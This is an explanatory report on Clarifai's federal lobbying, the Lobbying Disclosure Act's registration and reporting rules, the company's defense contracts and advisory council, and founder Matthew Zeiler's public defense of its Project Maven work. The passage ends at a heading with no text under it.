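# Clarifai's federal lobbying and its public positions on US AI policy

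## Clarifai's government business and the rules for disclosing lobbying

The machine-learning researcher Matthew Zeiler founded Clarifai, an American artificial intelligence (AI) company, in 2013. The company became known for computer vision, software that identifies what a photograph or video shows, and sold it to businesses and the US military. It also hired lobbyists in Washington and answered federal agencies' questions about buying AI, and Zeiler spoke publicly about how the military should use AI.

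Clarifai earned its early reputation at the 2013 ImageNet contest, a yearly competition in labeling photographs. It took the top five places in image classification, according to its company profile, *The Enterprise AI Platform*, which also reports more than 400,000 users. Its later product was a full development platform, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nebius snaps up Clarifai's compute orchestration tech and talent* (2026). Customers stored their data there, labeled it with an automated tool, searched it and trained models on it. Another service, compute orchestration, let a company manage its own servers and the machines it rented from cloud providers through a single portal.

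Defense and intelligence agencies had a use for such tools because drones and satellites collect more imagery than analysts can look at. Clarifai worked on Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to apply AI to drone footage and other intelligence data, and later recruited former senior officials as advisers on government work. Agencies that handle classified data often need software that can run on air-gapped machines, which have no connection to outside networks. Clarifai's software could do this, as Nebius' *The AI cloud will be won at the software layer* notes.

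In May 2023, Clarifai pitched to these buyers from a booth at GEOINT, a trade show for the geospatial-intelligence business. It offered demonstrations of automated data labeling and of models that customers could build from open-source models and their own data, using government case studies as examples. Visitors could book a meeting with Zeiler or with Bryan Minor, the vice president for the public sector. Under federal law, whether such a conversation counts as lobbying depends a good deal on the visitor's rank.

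### The Nebius deal of May 2026

Clarifai no longer exists in the form that won those customers. On May 12, 2026, Nebius (2026), an AI cloud company based in Amsterdam, announced that Clarifai's core engineering and research team was joining it, with Zeiler as senior vice president for research. Nebius also took a perpetual, non-exclusive license to Clarifai's software. The license by itself does not stop Clarifai from using the software or licensing it to others, but Nebius agreed to buy Clarifai's patents on compute orchestration and AI inference (running trained models). The parties did not disclose the price. SiliconANGLE called the transaction an "acqui-hire", a deal to hire a company's staff without buying the company.

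The license covers only the modern inference and orchestration technology. Nebius left out Clarifai's older computer-vision models and everything tied to its work for the US government and the military: the technology, what Clarifai sold them, and the "commercial arrangements", which could include the contracts themselves. Zeiler's account, Clarifai's *The Next Chapter* (2026), repeats these exclusions and adds the Clarifai brand and trademark to the list.

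So the remaining company kept its name, its older image-recognition models and its government business, but lost its founder and core engineers. Zeiler wrote that some staff would not move to Nebius. Neither he nor Nebius named a new chief executive or said how many people the remaining company employed or whether it would keep serving its government customers.

### Who has to register as a lobbyist

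The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 (LDA) requires paid federal lobbyists to register and then report every quarter whom they work for, on which issues, and for roughly how much money. Its definitions, which build on one another, are in title 2 of the U.S. Code, the official compilation of federal statutes.

The basic unit of the disclosure rules is the "lobbying contact", a spoken, written or electronic communication to a "covered" official, on a client's behalf, about one of four subjects: federal legislation; a federal rule, executive order, program or policy; the running of a federal program; or a nomination that needs Senate confirmation. The running of programs matters most for a company like Clarifai, because the statute expressly includes the negotiation, award and administration of federal contracts. Asking a senior enough official for a contract is therefore lobbying, even if the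 request has nothing to do with legislation.

Covered officials in Congress are the members and nearly all of their personal, committee and leadership staff. In the executive branch the circle is much smaller:

- the president, the vice president and everyone in the Executive Office of the President
- officials on the Executive Schedule, the pay scale for cabinet secretaries and other top appointees
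- military officers at grade O-7 or above, which in the Army means brigadier general and up
- political appointees in confidential or policy-making posts

A "lobbyist" is a person who is paid by a client, makes more than one lobbying contact for that client, and spends at least 20 percent of their time working for that client on "lobbying activities" over a three-month period. These include the contacts and the research, planning and drafting that support them.

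The 20 percent threshold is a share of the time spent on one client, so an outside consultant can reach it with far fewer hours of lobbying than an employee can. A consultant who works ten hours for a client in three months reaches it if two of those hours go to lobbying. An employee spends all her working time on one employer, so she reaches it only if she lobbies about one day a week. A chief executive who flies to Washington a few times a year will fall well below the threshold.

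Both halves of the definition have to meet in the same person. The Secretary of the Senate and the Clerk of the House, in their *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), give the example of a law firm with two lawyers on one account. One spends 15 percent of her time for the client on lobbying and makes some contacts; the other spends 25 percent and makes none. Neither is a lobbyist, and the firm need not register however much the client pays. (The two offices receive the filings and explain the rules, but their guidance does not have the force of law.)

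A lobbying firm also doesn't have to register for a client if its lobbying income from that client does not exceed, and is not expected to exceed, $3,500 in a quarter. For an organization that employs its own lobbyists, the threshold is $16,000 in quarterly lobbying expenses. Both amounts are adjusted every four years for changes in consumer prices. The current ones took effect on January 1, 2025 and will next change in 2029, according to the Clerk of the House's *Notices and Announcements*. In 2022, when Clarifai registered, they were $3,000 and $14,000.

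A firm that meets the tests must register within 45 days of the day the client retains it to make contacts or the day its lobbyist makes a second contact, whichever comes first. The lobbying firm files as the "registrant", and the company that pays it is the "client". A company that only hires an outside firm, as Clarifai hired Revere Federal Strategies, does not have to file anything for that firm's work.

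### What goes on the forms

A lobbying firm registers on form LD-1. The reporting sections of the U.S. Code (2018) require the firm to identify itself and its client and describe their business. The firm must state the general issue areas in which it expects to lobby and, as far as practicable, the specific issues. It must name each lobbyist and any covered post the lobbyist held in the previous 20 years. It must also name certain foreign owners or backers of the client, and any other organization that contributes more than $5,000 a quarter to the lobbying and actively participates in directing it.

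Form LD-2 follows within 20 days of the end of each quarter. For every general issue area, which the filer picks from a list of standard codes such as DEF for defense, it gives:

- the specific issues, with bill numbers and executive actions where possible
- the houses of Congress and the federal agencies that the lobbyists contacted
- the names of the lobbyists who worked on that area
- any foreign entity's interest in the issues

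The form also gives the firm's total lobbying income from the client that quarter as a single figure. On the issues line, the Secretary of the Senate and the Clerk of the House want an entry that a member of the public can understand without looking up the bill, so a bill number alone is not enough. For a long appropriations act, they want the relevant title or provisions. The firm files a report every quarter until it terminates the registration, and ticks a "no activity" box if it did no lobbying. Anyone can search the reports on the government's site, *Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA) Reports*.

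The income figure is a good-faith estimate. If income is below $5,000, the firm ticks "less than $5,000" and gives no amount. If it is $5,000 or more, the firm rounds it to the nearest $10,000, so $5,700 becomes $10,000.

Suppose a software company retains a lobbying firm from February 1, 2026 at $7,000 a month. One of the firm's employees will call on several congressional offices and spend half her time for this client on lobbying. She is a lobbyist under the Act, and the expected income of $21,000 a quarter is far above $3,500, so the firm must file an LD-1 by the middle of March. If the whole retainer pays for lobbying, its quarterly reports look like this:

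| Quarter | Lobbying income | Figure on the LD-2 | Report due |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2026 | $14,000 | $10,000 | April 20, 2026 |
| April–June 2026 | $21,000 | $20,000 | July 20, 2026 |
| July–September 2026 | $21,000 | $20,000 | October 20, 2026 |
| October–December 2026 | $21,000 | $20,000 | January 20, 2027 |
| Total | $77,000 | $70,000 | |

The client paid $77,000, and the public record adds up to $70,000. Working out the payments from the record is harder, because a reported $20,000 can stand for anything between about $15,000 and $25,000, or a monthly retainer of $5,000 to about $8,300. The form also covers only lobbying income. If a third of the same retainer paid for market research unrelated to lobbying, the reportable income for a full quarter would fall to $14,000 and the reported figure would halve to $10,000, though the client would be paying the same amount.

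For *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026), the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, asked the filers of 101 randomly selected quarterly lobbying reports for their paperwork. It estimates that filers could document their income or expenses for 94 percent of reports, and that about 2 percent of those were off by $10,000 or more. But about 22 percent of reports, give or take 9 points, may not have properly disclosed lobbyists' earlier government jobs, so a blank in that field is poor evidence that a lobbyist never held one.

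Violations of the Act carry civil fines of up to $200,000 each and criminal penalties of up to five years in prison, but the US Attorney's Office that enforces it told GAO of no civil or criminal action against any lobbyist in 2025. GAO's auditors did not look for people who lobbied without registering, because Congress has not asked them to.

### What the Act does not require

Neither form has a line for which side the client took, so a firm that fought for a provision and one that fought against it can file identical entries. The LD-2 also does not require lobbyists to name the officials they met, give the number or dates of the meetings, or report what either side said. Naming the institution, such as "House of Representatives" or "Department of Defense", is enough.

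Firms also combine several issues in one entry. *Feeling the Elephant*, by the blogger cainhillier, reviews lobbying reports on AI policy and highlights one that West Front Strategies filed for Microsoft for the last quarter of 2024. The report lists $60,000 and a single entry whose subjects include artificial intelligence, cloud computing, supply-chain security and government surveillance. Readers cannot tell how much of the money went to each subject, or which subjects were mentioned briefly and which took up most of the meeting.

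The rank rule exempts much of ordinary government selling from disclosure. Pressing a brigadier general to award a contract counts as a lobbying contact, but making the same case to a colonel, one grade lower, does not. The Secretary of the Senate and the Clerk of the House note that contacts with most career senior executives in the civil service don't count either. Technical discussions required by an existing contract are also exempt, though that exemption does not cover attempts to win a new one. A company selling software to the Pentagon may therefore do most of its persuading in contacts it doesn't have to disclose.

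Even a meeting with a covered official can go unreported if the company's own executive holds it. The guidance describes a defense contractor whose chief executive travels to Washington to see a covered Pentagon official about renewing a contract. He is not a lobbyist, because he spends less than 20 percent of his time on lobbying, but the contractor must count his plane ticket and part of his salary as lobbying expenses. This is only because the contractor has a lobbyist on its staff and is already registered. A company with no lobbyist of its own would file no report that could include the trip, and its outside firm's LD-2 lists only that firm's people.

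Trade associations also make a company's lobbying harder to trace. When an association lobbies, the U.S. Code treats the association, not its members, as the client. A member is therefore named in the disclosures only if it pays more than $5,000 a quarter toward the lobbying and helps direct it.

The Act also exempts much of what companies tell the government publicly. Speeches, articles, broadcast interviews, testimony to a congressional committee and written comments in a public proceeding are not lobbying contacts. Nor is a reply to a Federal Register notice asking for the public's views, provided it goes to the official named in the notice. If a firm prepares such a document to support its private lobbying, however, the hours count as lobbying activity. A company that only answers an agency's public request for comment does not have to report it. Many agencies publish the answers they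 receive, so readers can learn what the company wanted, which they can't learn from an LD-2.

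## What the lobbying filings show

Clarifai appears in the federal lobbying database as a client of Revere Federal Strategies, a small firm in Gambrills, Maryland. The client entry lists the company's name as Clarifai Inc., its business as "artificial intelligence" and its state as Delaware. The registration took effect on February 14, 2022.

A firm has to register only when its work meets the Act's tests, so unless Revere registered out of caution, Clarifai was paying for repeated contacts with covered officials and not just for advice. If the 45-day registration period began on the effective date, the LD-1 was due by March 31, 2022, and the first quarterly report on April 20.

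The client entry has no fields for money, issues or the offices contacted, so by itself it can't establish how much Clarifai paid, or whether any filing for the company lists:

- the defense appropriations act, the yearly law that provides the money for US defense programs
- the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets defense policy and authorizes programs
- AI procurement
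- AI regulation

All four remain open here, and so does the date on which the work ended, if it has.

The entry also doesn't cover anyone else who may have lobbied for Clarifai. The LD-1 instructions require a lobbying firm to file a separate registration for each client, and the database keeps a separate client entry for each firm, so a second firm's work would appear under another number. A company with lobbyists on its own staff registers by ticking a box marked "Self". This report does not establish whether Clarifai used another firm or its own lobbyists, before 2022 or after. Around 2021 Clarifai also recruited the retired generals Robert Ashley and Barbara Fast to an advisory council, but serving on an advisory council does not by itself make someone a lobbyist.

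### Revere Federal Strategies and Eric Snelgrove

Revere describes itself in the database as a "government relations firm for high-growth small businesses". The Clarifai entry lists Revere's founder and chief executive, Eric Snelgrove, only as the firm's contact. He probably handled Clarifai's lobbying too, since he is the only lobbyist named in eight Revere filings for seven other clients between 2022 and 2025.

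Snelgrove is a former professional staff member of the House Armed Services Committee, which drafts the House version of the NDAA, according to Common Mission Project's *Eric Snelgrove*, a biography from the nonprofit behind the university course Hacking for Defense. He led the minority party's staff on the subcommittee for intelligence, emerging threats and capabilities, where he oversaw more than $50 billion in defense programs. He also advised members of Congress on subjects including science and technology, cyberspace and special operations forces. Earlier he held senior posts at Joint Special Operations Command, where his work included surveillance and reconnaissance, and he served in Iraq and Afghanistan as an Air Force intelligence officer. Federation of American Scientists' *Eric Snelgrove* uses nearly the same words, so both biographies probably rest on his own account.

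He was an obvious fit for a company that sold image analysis to the military, but that doesn't show what Clarifai asked him to do.

Revere's filings disclose his covered position only as "former professional staff member" with the committee. They don't mention that he led the staff of the subcommittee that dealt with new technology. Other lobbyists' entries give more detail. *Lobbying by Reveal Technology Inc*, a page in the lobbying database of the news organization ProPublica, lists each post Daniel Sennott held at the same committee, from subcommittee staff lead to minority staff director.

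### What Revere reported for other clients

Revere's reports for companies other than Clarifai show how the firm usually fills in the forms. For the second quarter of 2023, Revere Federal Strategies (2023) reported $30,000 from Elroy Air, an aerospace company. The table adds Revere's 2023 report for GeneInfoSec, its January and July 2024 reports for Modern Intelligence, and its 2025 reports for Conductor AI and Manifest Cyber.

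| Client | Business, as described | Quarter | Income | Specific issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeneInfoSec | Biosecurity and molecular cryptography | Q2 2023 | $12,000 | FY24 defense appropriations |
| Elroy Air | Aerospace | Q2 2023 | $30,000 | FY24 defense appropriations and NDAA |
| Modern Intelligence | Artificial intelligence | Q4 2023 | $10,000 | FY24 defense appropriations and NDAA |
| Modern Intelligence | Artificial intelligence | Q2 2024 | $10,000 | FY25 defense appropriations and NDAA |
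| Conductor AI | Artificial intelligence | Q1 2025 | $21,000 | FY26 defense appropriations and NDAA |
| Manifest Cyber | Cybersecurity | Q1 2025 | $21,000 | FY26 defense appropriations and NDAA |

All six reports use a single issue code, DEF for defense, and name Snelgrove as the lobbyist. They list contacts with the House and Senate but not with the Defense Department or any other federal agency. If these companies were also pitching their products to the department, they did so through their own people or in contacts that Revere did not have to report.

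Revere Federal Strategies' *Lobbying Registration* for Hedron Space, a space technology company, took effect in June 2022, and Revere's registration for the software company Nominal took effect in January 2024. Both also use the code DEF and name the two annual defense bills, defense appropriations and the NDAA. Defense appropriations appears in all eight filings and the NDAA in seven. AI procurement and AI regulation appear in none of them, even those for AI companies.

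Modern Intelligence, also an AI company, is the closest comparison to Clarifai. Its registration took effect on March 1, 2022, fifteen days after Clarifai's. It is reasonable to guess that Clarifai's reports also listed the code DEF and the two bills. Guessing the fee is much riskier because Revere's income varied a good deal between clients. In one quarter of 2023, Revere reported two and a half times as much income from Elroy Air as from GeneInfoSec.

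Revere did not always round to the nearest $10,000, since it entered amounts of $12,000 and $21,000. Its $10,000 entries could therefore be exact or rounded from anything between $5,000 and about $15,000.

Even the year of the defense bills a client is interested in is hard to predict from its registration date. Fiscal year 2024 (FY24) ran from October 2023 to September 2024, and Congress normally works on a fiscal year's defense bills during the previous calendar year. Nominal followed that schedule when it registered in January 2024 and listed the FY25 bills. But Hedron Space listed the FY24 bills when it registered in June 2022, while Congress was writing the FY23 bills. A client that registered in February 2022 might have wanted something in the FY23 bills, the FY24 bills or both.

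### What "FY24 Defense Appropriations" reveals about a client

Those three words are the whole issue entry in Revere's report for GeneInfoSec. They identify the bill and the year, and together with the list of bodies contacted, they show that the client was working through Congress. They also suggest that the client was more interested in money than in policy, but only weakly, because appropriations acts also contain policy instructions.

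The same three words on the form could describe several different requests. Suppose a company sells software that finds vehicles in drone footage. Its lobbyist might ask Congress to add $5 million to an Army program that tests such software, though the company would still have to win a contract to receive any of that money. The lobbyist might instead ask the committee to urge the Army, in the report that accompanies the bill, to consider commercial products before building its own. Or the lobbyist might defend a program in which the company already has a contract, or try to cut funding for a rival's program.

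The NDAA is even broader. It can change how the Pentagon buys software, order a study of a new technology or restrict how the armed forces use it. Members of Congress also attach provisions that have little to do with defense, because the bill passes nearly every year. A client whose report lists only the NDAA may have lobbied on AI procurement or even AI regulation, so the absence of those phrases from Revere's filings is weak evidence that the subjects never came up.

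Revere's entries don't name the relevant title or provisions, which the official guidance calls for, but some other firms' entries at least identify the subject. Filings reproduced in a ProPublica database name the AI Labeling Act of 2023 and its disclosure provisions, and one entry refers to "mitigating catastrophic risks from advanced, general-purpose artificial intelligence". A 2026 report by another lobbying firm, also under the code DEF, specifies strategic competition and AI as its areas of interest in the FY27 NDAA, and lists contacts with the Defense, State and Commerce departments as well as Congress.

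### Revere's clients and the wider AI lobby

Revere reported far smaller sums than the leading AI companies spend on lobbying. Anthropic spent nearly $2 million in the second quarter of 2026 and OpenAI $1.2 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Microsoft spent $2.69 million, Google $3.57 million and Meta $5.99 million. Meta was still the biggest spender among the large technology companies in the third quarter, at $5.9 million, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). For the first quarter, Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) counted $20 million from 11 technology and AI companies and their trade associations.

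Much of the AI developers' lobbying spending is recent. Axios reports that Anthropic spent $3.1 million in all of 2025 and passed that total in the first six months of 2026. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report, puts Anthropic's half-year spending at $3.53 million, nearly triple the figure a year earlier, and OpenAI's at $2.22 million, nearly double. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, 61 percent more than a year earlier. The three have spent roughly $37 million since the start of 2024, about half of it in 2026. Clarifai's registration with Revere came well before this increase.

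The largest of Revere's six reported fees, $30,000, is about 1.5 percent of what Anthropic spent in that one quarter of 2026. The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because the two figures measure different things. Revere's is one firm's income from one client. A company that files for itself reports all its lobbying costs, which, as the Public Affairs Council (2026), an association of public affairs professionals, explains, include:

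- its own employees' pay for time spent lobbying, plus overhead
- outside consultants' fees
- coalition dues, and the share of trade association dues that pays for lobbying
- travel

If a company pays a year's dues at once, the full amount counts in that quarter, so a jump from one quarter to the next may partly reflect when the dues were paid. Outside firms' fees are reported twice, once in the company's total and once as the firm's income, so adding up every report that mentions a company overstates its spending.

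Anthropic's lobbying was also broader than the lobbying in Revere's filings. Axios reports that in the second quarter of 2026 Anthropic lobbied on export controls, cybersecurity, AI safety standards and Defense Department procurement, and that its lobbyists met members of both houses of Congress and officials at the White House and the Commerce and Treasury departments. POGO notes that some AI companies favor more oversight, so a large lobbying total does not by itself show that a company opposes regulation.

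Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* counted more than 3,500 lobbyists on AI issues, including data centers and autonomous vehicles, in five years of disclosures. The consumer advocacy group wants AI regulated and blames the surge in lobbyists for holding regulation back. Its definition is broad enough to include a lobbyist who works only on a data center's power supply. But any count based on the issues that lobbyists report can also miss people. Revere's reports for Modern Intelligence mention artificial intelligence only in the description of the client, so a search of the issues line for "artificial intelligence" would not find them. If Revere filled in Clarifai's reports the same way, the search would miss those too.

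## What Clarifai told agencies about buying and using AI

Clarifai was much more open about what it wanted federal agencies to buy than about what it wanted from Congress. Its fullest statement is Zeiler's *Taking the guesswork out of AI adoption*, a one-page article in the November/December 2021 issue of FCW, a magazine for federal technology managers. The article recommends a single platform for training and running AI models, an open architecture, and "low-code" tools that require little programming.

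The article was a paid placement. Clarifai's page is labeled "Sponsored content" in the copy that the software reseller Carahsoft distributes. Edwards (2021) summarized the article for the trade site GovConWire that December without mentioning the label, so readers there could easily have taken it for an ordinary opinion piece.

Roughly the first half gives general advice and never mentions Clarifai. Zeiler then makes the sales case, saying that Clarifai offers the whole AI life cycle in one platform, that the platform runs in the cloud, in data centers, on small devices in the field or on air-gapped machines, and that its research team's papers have more than 170,000 citations. The general advice describes the product Clarifai was selling. It may still be good advice, but it doesn't help an agency choose between Clarifai and another all-in-one supplier. Zeiler gives no prices, test results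 or examples of agencies that had followed his advice.

### The case for one platform, and the risk of one supplier

Zeiler's best argument for a single platform is that AI is not a "set it and forget it" technology, because a model has to keep learning from new data. Suppose analysts notice that a model keeps mistaking water tanks for fuel trucks, and they correct its labels. If the labeling tool, the training software and the running model come from three suppliers, someone has to move those corrections between them, often by writing code to convert the files. On one platform, the corrections can go straight into the next round of training. Zeiler also argued that centralizing improves security, but he didn't explain how. A single system is easier to monitor than several, though a break-in may expose more.

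The main objection is that the agency comes to depend on one supplier. Its labels, models and staff training all build up around one company's product, so leaving gets more expensive every year. Toh and Ayoub (2026) raise a related worry in *The Business of Military AI*, a report for the Brennan Center for Justice. They warn that because many military AI systems are proprietary, the Pentagon itself may lack the data it needs to monitor their performance.

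A supplier can also change after an agency signs a contract with it. In March 2026 the Air Force Research Laboratory gave Clarifai a research contract that runs to December 2027, according to HigherGov's *FA864926P0013* (2026), an entry in a commercial contract database. About ten weeks later, Nebius announced that it was taking on Clarifai's core engineers but not its government work.

An open architecture would reduce this dependence if it let an agency replace part or all of the system. Zeiler claimed only that openness "ensures interoperability with other technology", and he never defined "open". The reseller DLT advertises Clarifai's platform to government buyers as having an open API, an interface through which other programs can send it images and get predictions back. Such an interface makes a product easy to connect, which matters to an agency with many older systems. But to switch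 vendors, the agency also needs the legal right and the technical means to take its labeled data and trained models to a competitor, and Zeiler mentioned neither.

Low-code tools are meant to let people who know a subject build AI models without being expert programmers. An imagery analyst, for example, may immediately recognize a missile launcher from above but not know how to program a model to find one. With a low-code tool, she could build the model herself instead of waiting for one of the agency's few AI specialists. Zeiler went further and claimed that "even the least technical operators" could build "world-class AI solutions".

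But building a model is easier than finding out whether it works. If the analyst trains a truck detector on summer images and tests it on more images from the same week, it will probably score well but may fail in snow. Good software can run some checks automatically, but the user still has to know which conditions to test. Toh and Ayoub warn that military operators may defer too readily to an algorithm's recommendations, which would make such a failure harder to catch.

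Clarifai was more careful when it wrote for specialists. Inknowvation's *Region Reduction* (2023) reproduces Clarifai's proposals to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes satellite and other imagery, for software to help work out where a photograph was taken. Clarifai told the agency that training a single model to name the region directly would take "extreme amounts of data and labelling". It proposed using several models to pick out different clues, such as a city landmark or the vegetation in open country, to narrow the area an analyst had to search. Clarifai was also selling its own platform, which would link the models, but it told the agency plainly what one model could not do, and the magazine article includes no similar caution.

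### The Public Sector Advisory Council

In 2021 Clarifai recruited four former officials to a council that it said was aimed at "fostering the understanding and use of AI by government agencies".

In February, Clarifai announced the appointment of Lieutenant General Robert Ashley, who had directed the Defense Intelligence Agency and before that was the Army's senior intelligence officer. Zeiler said Ashley's knowledge of what agencies need would help customers with video analysis, data labeling and predictive maintenance (forecasting when equipment will break down). On Clarifai's blog, he added that Ashley would help guide the company's public sector business.

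Major General Barbara Fast followed in April. She had been director of intelligence for the multinational forces in Iraq and then spent more than a decade running federal defense businesses for companies such as Boeing and CGI. According to Clarifai, Zeiler gave both careers as reasons for appointing her. Leishman reported in *Clarifai, Army Sign R&D Agreement for EO/IR Data Labeling Effort* that when the Army agreed to test Clarifai's labeling tool on infrared imagery, Fast, speaking for the company, said that working with commercial companies would reduce the time and risk of the Army's research.

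Jacqueline Tame joined in May. She had been acting deputy director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), which was then the Pentagon's central AI office, and had led its dealings with the White House and Congress. She had also worked for the House intelligence committee. In Clarifai's announcement, Zeiler called her one of the few people to have "successfully worked with Congress to define and fund" the government's AI policy. None of the four announcements came closer to discussing legislation, but Zeiler was praising work she did before joining Clarifai. According to Clarifai's blog, her job at the company was to guide research and development.

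Ellen Lord, appointed in June, had been under secretary of defense for acquisition and sustainment, the official in charge of Pentagon purchasing. Before that she ran the defense manufacturer Textron Systems. Clarifai credited her with simplifying and speeding up the Pentagon's hardware and software purchases, and Zeiler said she would help bring the company's AI to government missions.

### When an adviser has to register

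An adviser can tell Clarifai which Army office has money for video analysis without making a lobbying contact. If she calls two House staff members and asks them to fund that office's program, she makes two contacts. With those two contacts, she becomes a lobbyist if Clarifai pays her and she reaches the 20 percent threshold.

Who then has to register depends on whether she is an employee or a self-employed consultant. If she is an employee, Clarifai has to register, but only if it exceeds the higher spending threshold for organizations with their own lobbyists. If she is a consultant, the Secretary of the Senate and the Clerk of the House treat her as a lobbying firm, so in 2021 the lower threshold of $3,000 a quarter applied. For example, if she worked 30 hours for Clarifai in a quarter at $600 an hour and spent six of those hours preparing for and making the two calls, lobbying would take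 exactly 20 percent of her time and earn her $3,600, so she would have to register. If she spent five hours on the calls, she would not have to. Stock options can count as income too, which matters at a startup. Clarifai's announcements don't mention whether or how it paid the four advisers.

Former senior Pentagon officials also face a temporary ban on lobbying the department. The Department of Defense's *Prohibition of Lobbying Activity by Former DoD Senior Officials* (2020) applies the ban to those who left after December 12, 2017. It lasts one year for brigadier generals, major generals and civilians of similar rank, and two years for higher ranks, including lieutenant generals such as Ashley. It did not apply to Fast, who left the Army before the 2017 cutoff.

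The ban covers lobbying contacts with senior Pentagon officials, and lobbying elsewhere in the executive branch on Pentagon matters such as contracts. It doesn't cover lobbying Congress, and it allows a former official to take part in a bid or answer a published request for information. The law that created the ban sets no penalty, but separate criminal restrictions on former officials may also apply.

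Clarifai's announcements contain no evidence that any of the four lobbied for the company.

### Tradewinds and the Air Force video contract

In June 2024 Clarifai announced that the Pentagon had rated its product "Awardable" in the Tradewinds Solutions Marketplace, an online catalog of AI and data products. Companies submit a pitch video, which the Pentagon scores in a competition. Government buyers with an account can watch the successful videos and award a contract based on that competition. The rating itself brings no money and doesn't oblige anyone to buy. Clarifai presented the rating as recognition of its products' "excellence, reliability, and potential to drive innovation".

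In April 2025, Clarifai announced a contract from the Air Force Research Laboratory for software to find and label objects in full-motion video, the continuous footage that drones record. The company said the software would reduce the mental load on analysts and speed up decisions, and that its partner, the Texas Defense Innovation Forum, would help turn the research into something the Air Force could use. Jonathan Padgett, whom Clarifai had hired to lead its public sector sales, said the award showed "the Air Force's commitment to accelerating AI adoption across mission-critical workflows". Clarifai did not state the contract's value or how accurate the software had to be.

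### How much federal money Clarifai received

Sweetspot's *CLARIFAI, INC*, an entry in a commercial directory of federal contractors, gives these totals. They are not official figures from USAspending.gov, the government's spending site.

| Type of award | Number | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, from the Air Force | 5 | $2,246,301 |
| Direct, from Washington Headquarters Services, a Pentagon support agency | 1 | $140,928 |
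| All direct awards | 6 | $2,387,229 |
| Subawards | 2 | $10,618,334 |

The direct total is too low. Sweetspot shows no active awards, so its total can't include the $1,249,676 Air Force contract of March 2026. A publishing delay may explain this, because Pentagon contract data become public only 90 days after signing, according to the General Services Administration. Adding that contract brings the direct total to about $3.6 million. The contract was a small-business research award for using AI to help analysts interpret imagery, and HigherGov counts 655 bids.

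The direct total also excludes any money from Clarifai's two research contracts with the NGA between 2021 and 2023, since the two agencies in the table account for the full amount. Payments for software bought through a reseller such as DLT might appear only under the reseller's name. Toh and Ayoub add that defense bodies with intelligence missions may classify some or all of their AI spending.

The subawards total $10.6 million, more than four times the $2.4 million in direct contracts listed in the directory. Clarifai almost certainly received this money from larger contractors, since it could hardly have passed on more than its contracts were worth. Sweetspot doesn't name those contractors. In 2021, Clarifai said it was supplying algorithms for the data platform of Palantir, a much larger defense software company, as part of the Army's TITAN ground-station program. Contractors often pay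 for such work through subcontracts, but there is no evidence that either subaward came from Palantir.

If these figures are roughly right, Clarifai earned most of its recorded federal money on other companies' contracts, so it had a financial interest in whether Congress funded those companies' programs, even where the budget didn't name Clarifai.

### What the sales material says about legislation

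It is fairly clear that Clarifai wanted federal agencies to buy commercial AI, preferably as one product, and to adopt it faster. In Clarifai's *Welcoming Major General Barbara Fast, U.S. Army, Ret* (2021), Zeiler wrote approvingly of a government that "embraces private sector commercial solutions". He welcomed Tame as a partner in "re-envisioning" how the government works with technology companies.

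It is much harder to infer Clarifai's position on a bill from these statements. Clarifai named no bill in the article, the four appointment announcements or the two contract announcements, and it didn't ask Congress for money or for a change in the procurement rules. Companies write such announcements to please a new adviser and impress customers, and have little reason to take a contentious position on legislation in them.

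Zeiler's article is also general enough to fit opposite positions on the same bill. For example, Congress could consider requiring AI suppliers to hand over trained models and labeled data when a contract ends. Zeiler recommended an open architecture, which might be a reason to support the bill, because agencies could then combine products more easily. But he also recommended a single platform, and a company that wants agencies to keep everything on its own platform might oppose the bill. The article therefore doesn't show which side Clarifai would have taken.

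## What Zeiler and Clarifai said about military AI, facial recognition and regulation

Zeiler spoke more frankly about military AI than about legislation, mostly because employees and reporters pressed him on it. In June 2018 Amy Liu, who worked on Project Maven at Clarifai, complained to the Defense Department that the company had suffered a security breach. She then told Wired about Clarifai's part in the project, according to Bloomberg's *How One AI Startup Decided to Embrace Military Work, Despite Controversy*. Zeiler at first would not confirm Clarifai's involvement to Wired, but a day later he defended the work on the company's blog.

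### The defense of Project Maven

In Clarifai's *Why We're Part of Project Maven* (2018), Zeiler said the goal of the work was to save the lives of soldiers and civilians. He called this "unequivocally aligned" with the company's mission of speeding up human progress with AI. He wrote that the Pentagon was using the same version of the software that any developer could get, and that the capabilities also had civilian uses, such as disaster response and search and rescue. He added that serving society's interests included serving America's security.

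Zeiler didn't explain how Maven would save lives. The post never mentions drones or weapons, though the project's first task was to apply computer vision to drones in the campaign against ISIS, according to NPR's 2019 story *When Technology Can Be Used to Build Weapons*. He also didn't name any use of the software that Clarifai would refuse. The closest he came to setting a limit was a promise to "continually evaluate our role in all projects".

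His point about the ordinary version of the software suggests that Clarifai was not building a special targeting tool for the Pentagon. But software that can find a stranded family from the air can also find a target, and a company that sells everyone the same product has little idea what each buyer does with it.

In much of the post, Zeiler rebutted Liu's allegations. He wrote that the "breach" was an untargeted bot on an isolated research server, and that an independent security firm had helped establish that it reached no data or code. He also wrote that everyone on the project knew the nature of the work, and that two employees who wanted to leave it had moved to other projects. But three former employees told Bloomberg that Zeiler did not at first fully explain the project even to the people working on it. Zeiler told NPR that the team got a briefing "before even writing a single line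 of code".

Later in 2018, Zeiler gave Bloomberg a commercial reason that he had left out of the post. He said government contracting "has the potential to grow faster than the commercial side", and Bloomberg paraphrased him as saying he had always seen Maven as a tryout with the Defense Department. Liu put the contract at $7 million for six months. Clarifai declined to comment on the figure. Three people familiar with the project said the contract was much larger than any of the company's commercial deals.

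Clarifai was then opening a Washington subsidiary, Neural Net One, to pursue defense and intelligence contracts and work in border security, disaster relief and environmental monitoring. Three people recalled that the company had decided a few years earlier to avoid military contracts. Zeiler acknowledged the early discussions but said he had never ruled out military work. He expected the controversy to fade as people saw what the technology could do, and asked whether a parent whose child had been kidnapped would want the best tools or "stuff from the 70s and 80s". That use is much easier to defend than analyzing drone video for the military.

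### The 2019 interviews

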